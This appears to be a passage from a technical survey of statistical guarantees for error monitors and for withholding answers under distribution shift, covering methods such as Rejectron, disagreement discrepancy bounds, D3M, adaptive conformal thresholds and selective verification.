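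With n labelled examples and n unlabelled deployment inputs, let

ε* = √(8v·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system accepts wrong answers on at most a share 2ε* of deployment inputs and would withhold answers on at most a share ε* of inputs from the original distribution. For v = 10 and δ = 5%, the limit on accepted errors is about 20% with 100,000 labelled examples and 2.3% with ten million. A better algorithm could not improve this much in general, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some classes, the sum of the accepted-error and withheld-answer shares cannot shrink faster than √(v/n). Ordinary learning without a shift achieves roughly v/n.

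Coverage in deployment has no such guarantee. The share of withheld answers can exceed ε* by as much as the total variation distance between the two input distributions. A model trained on lung scans from before 2019 might withhold every answer about patients with COVID-19, which would be safe but not useful.

The assumption about the labelling rule is demanding. If even the best function in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and withheld answers below some constant multiple of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. The guarantee also does not cover a change in the law that makes old answers wrong, because that changes the labelling rule.

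Rejectron uses the rival functions c rather than the model's own confidence. These functions act somewhat like monitors, although they are not trained on the model's errors. To protect an existing base model, a developer could instead apply the algorithm to a monitor. Then h would predict whether each answer is right, and the system would accept an answer only if h predicted "right" and no rival function disagreed. The known class would have to contain the exact rule for which answers are wrong. In the two-group example, no such rule exists if the question does not determine which hard answers are wrong.

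A variant called URejectron uses no labels to decide where to withhold answers, so it can work with a classifier trained separately. Goldwasser and colleagues tested it with a classifier trained on lower-case handwritten letters. When given a mixture of lower-case and capital letters, the simplest version of URejectron withheld answers mostly on the capitals.

### Testing a whole batch of inputs

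Rejectron must find the best-fitting function in a class, which can take an impractical amount of computation. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) look for faster methods by testing the deployment sample as a whole. Their learner either rejects the sample or returns a classifier whose error rate in deployment is at most ε. It must accept with high probability when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, so it cannot meet the guarantee by always rejecting. It may still reject a sample when the shift is harmless.

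One version of the test compares the averages of features, and of products of a few features, between the training and deployment inputs. If any of these averages differ too much, the learner rejects the sample. Otherwise it fits a low-degree polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two low-degree polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the kind of averages the test compares. If the sample passes, two such polynomials that are close on the training inputs are therefore close on the deployment inputs. The guarantee covers any labelling rule that lies between two low-degree polynomials with a small average squared difference, such as a small decision tree on random binary inputs.

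The method assumes that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a normal distribution, but assumes nothing about the deployment inputs. In the basic version, the labelling rule must also belong to the known class and stay the same between training and deployment. If either condition fails, the guaranteed error rate grows in proportion to λ, the smallest total of training and deployment error that any function in the class achieves. Klivans and colleagues proved that some dependence on λ is unavoidable. Since λ depends on the deployment labels, one cannot tell from unlabelled data whether it is small.

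The assumption about training inputs also seems hard to avoid. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a method for rejecting whole samples can be efficiently converted into one for withholding individual answers, if both have to work for every training distribution. Known hardness results for withholding individual answers therefore also apply to rejecting whole samples, even for linear classifiers.

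Researchers have extended these methods under restricted conditions. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first efficient algorithms that withhold individual answers for linear rules and some other basic classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) allows for noisy labels. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the test of whole samples to neural networks that predict numbers, again with conditions on the training inputs. Its fastest algorithm is for networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model.

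A test of the whole sample can be a check before using an error monitor, but it cannot replace the monitor. The test returns its own classifier instead of certifying an existing base model, and if it rejects the sample, it does not identify which answers are doubtful.

### Measuring how much plausible models disagree

Rejectron withholds answers where plausible models disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to estimate how high the error rate could be if the system accepted every answer. For a base model h and another model c, they define

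Δ(h, c) = (disagreement on deployment inputs) − (disagreement on labelled inputs).

If c were the true labelling rule, disagreement would be error, so the rise in the base model's error rate would be exactly Δ(h, c). Nobody knows the true rule, so they search for a critic, a model that makes Δ as large as possible. They then assume that the true rule's Δ is no larger than the critic's, which gives

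deployment error ≤ labelled error + Δ(h, critic) + a margin for sampling.

For example, suppose a base model is wrong on 10% of labelled inputs. If the critic disagrees with it on 2% of labelled inputs and 15% of deployment inputs, the bound on its deployment error is 23% plus the margin. Unlike Rejectron's guarantee, this bound does not require the true rule to belong to the class of critics. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that their assumption is plausible because the true labels were not chosen to make this particular model fail. They call the bound "almost" provable because it depends on that assumption.

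The bound also depends on how well the search for a critic works. Disagreement is hard to maximise directly, so training minimises a smoother substitute loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that minimising some of these losses does not maximise Δ. The resulting critic can disagree too little, which lowers the bound, possibly below the true error rate. The paper proposes another loss to reduce this risk.

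In the two-group example, the bound fails after the law changes. The input distribution is unchanged, so every fixed critic has a Δ of zero, apart from sampling variation. The bound stays near 10%, but the error rate rises to 13%.

This method needs no trained monitor, but it trains a critic for each deployment sample. It bounds an average error rate and does not flag individual answers. A developer could also apply it to only the accepted inputs, whether a monitor or the model's own confidence selected them, but would then have to make the assumption about those inputs.

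### Raising an alarm without labels

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) also uses disagreement, but to detect when a model is getting worse. Its method, D3M, gives a classifier a final layer that produces a distribution over possible outputs. For each batch of inputs, D3M samples many alternative sets of answers from this distribution and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers.

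The developer repeats this for many batches of held-out inputs to find the normal range. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm if a batch's highest disagreement rate is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the held-out rates. This is meant to limit the false alarm rate to α when the inputs have not changed, where a false alarm applies to a whole batch rather than to a correct answer. Detecting a real decline requires further assumptions, including that a change in the inputs caused it.

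The table compares the share of harmful shifts detected by D3M and an earlier method, Detectron, with batches of 50 inputs.

| Dataset | D3M | Detectron |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 69% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (images) | 74% | 83% |
| Camelyon-17 (tissue images) | 99% | 96% |

D3M has the practical advantage of not needing the training data after deployment, but it does not detect more overall. Its averages include only runs in which the false alarm rate stayed below α, so they do not show how often D3M exceeded that limit.

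A useful alarm should ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether D3M does this, using hospital records from 2017 onwards and a model that predicted whether patients would die within 14 days. The patient data changed over time, but the model's performance barely fell. D3M did not raise the alarm, while methods that measured only changes in the inputs often did. In another test, the researchers took a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data. As the share of older patients grew, the model became less accurate and D3M detected the problem more often.

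D3M does not need a separate monitor because it uses the base model's own uncertainty, but it needs more than a single confidence score. It does not work for a language model that classifies inputs by following a prompt. A separate monitor could help in that case if it were a classifier with the required final layer. D3M could then warn that the monitor itself might be getting worse.

### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

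With labels from the deployment data, a system can adapt even when the chance of error on each input changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust how cautious a conformal method is after each outcome. Applied to a monitor's miss rate, with t counting only the base model's errors, the rule is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t).

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used to set the current threshold, and miss_t is 1 if the monitor missed error t and 0 if it flagged it. A miss makes the next threshold stricter, and a flagged error makes it slightly looser. The number γ sets the size of these adjustments.

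After T errors, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT). This bound is deterministic and holds for any sequence of inputs and labels. If α and α₁ are both 5% and γ is 0.01, the difference is at most 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 errors and about 1 point after 10,000.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this is a weaker kind of guarantee than the others because it covers only the average over the stream. With γ at 0.01, a monitor that had caught errors for a long time could miss about a hundred in a row before the rule made it flag everything. The average could still be close to 5% if the monitor correctly flagged enough errors before or after. Someone who used the system during the bad period would have had almost no protection.

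The rule works with any score, including the model's own confidence. But it requires a record of every error, including errors in accepted answers. If someone has to check every answer to find these errors, the monitor saves no work.

### Checking only some answers

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes Selective Strong Verification, a method that reduces how often answers are sent to a reliable checker. It is a precursor to Hajihashemi and Shen's system and uses one easily computed score instead of several verifiers. The method accepts answers that score above an upper threshold and rejects those below a lower one. It sends the rest, along with a random fraction of the clear cases, to the reliable checker.

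The upper threshold changes only when a check finds a wrong answer. It rises by η(1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it and falls by ηα/q otherwise. Here q is the chance that the system would check that answer, and η controls the step size. Dividing by q makes up for similar errors that the system did not check. The rises and falls balance when a share α of wrong answers scores above the threshold. The lower threshold works the same way for correct answers that the system rejects.

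After N wrong answers, the miss rate is at most

α + (1 + 2η/q_min)/(ηN) + √(2·ln(4/δ)/(N·q_min)) + ln(4/δ)/(3N·q_min),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of which answers to check. Here q_min is the smallest chance of a check. If q_min is 10%, η is 0.05 and δ is 5%, the extra terms add 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. A base model with a 10% error rate would take about a million answers to make that many errors.

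The method can be useful in practice long before its bound becomes informative. Kiyani and colleagues tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, where one wrong digit usually makes the puzzle impossible to finish. The language model solved 44.2% of puzzles when a reliable checker examined every step and 33.6% when the system used only the quick score. With a 1% target for each kind of mistake, Selective Strong Verification solved 43.1% and used 46% fewer reliable checks than checking every step. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick score was less informative, it solved 60% with about 2 reliable checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when the reliable checker was always used.

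In those tests, the rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers settled near the 15% target. Hajihashemi and Shen found much larger errors when they ran the same method with small language models as the cheap verifiers. With a 20% target on competition mathematics, the system accepted 77% of wrong answers with one verifier and 58% with another. These results do not contradict the theorem, because its extra terms can still be large in a test of only 400 problems with five sampled answers each. With a 10% chance of a check and η at 0.01, for example, those terms are still about 69 percentage points after 500 wrong answers.

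Their own method kept both error rates below 20% on all four datasets. It learns which verifier to use, and on the mathematics problems it chose the one that needs less compute 55% of the time for easy questions and 19% of the time for hard ones. It also combines the verifier's score with the agreement among the base model's sampled answers. This agreement is a form of the base model's own confidence, and much of the improvement may have come from it, because the verifiers gave even wrong mathematics answers an average score of about 0.83.

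Their proof also needs a correction because it treats the number of wrong answers sent to each verifier as fixed, although the system chooses verifiers at random. Allowing for every possible number fixes this but makes the main extra term nearly twice as large for a stream of a million answers.

Neither theorem requires a separate monitor or assumes that the score is good. With a poor score, the system has to send more answers for checking. Both guarantees are averages over the whole stream, and Kiyani and colleagues note that their thresholds depend on the question only through the score. The miss rate can therefore be much higher on one subject than on the rest.

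### Monitoring the assumptions

A system can also monitor whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues do this for vehicles and robots controlled by neural networks in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022). Before deployment, verification software proves that the system is safe under certain assumptions, for example that it moves as its equations predict and that sensor noise stays within limits. During operation, a separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds. A composition function then combines these estimates into one confidence that the proof applies.

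If two assumptions both have to hold, the simplest choice is to multiply the monitors' estimates, M₁·M₂. Let e₁ and e₂ be the monitors' largest calibration errors. Under some independence conditions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that when the product equals x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

max(0, x − e₁) · max(0, x − e₂).

With a product of 90% and calibration errors of 5 points, this guarantees only 72%, but the same conditions allow a better bound. When the product is fixed at x, M₁ is high whenever M₂ is low, so the average of M₁ times the average of M₂ is at least x. The probability that both assumptions hold is then at least x − e₁ − e₂ + e₁e₂, or about 80% in this example.

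Ruchkin and colleagues warn that assuming independence may not be cautious if the assumptions can fail for the same reason. As in two-channel safety systems, a shared cause of failure makes backups less reliable than independence implies. When both assumptions have to hold, a shared cause means that multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both hold, which is safer than overestimating it.

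In tests on a car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle, the combined confidence was better calibrated than the individual monitors and helped predict safety violations.

Similar monitors could check an error detector's assumptions, even if the detector uses the base model's own confidence to flag answers. D3M could monitor the inputs for harmful changes, and random checks could reveal changes in the chance of error that unlabelled inputs cannot. But developers also calibrate these monitors on past data, so a new kind of shift can break the original guarantee and make the monitors' estimates wrong at the same time.
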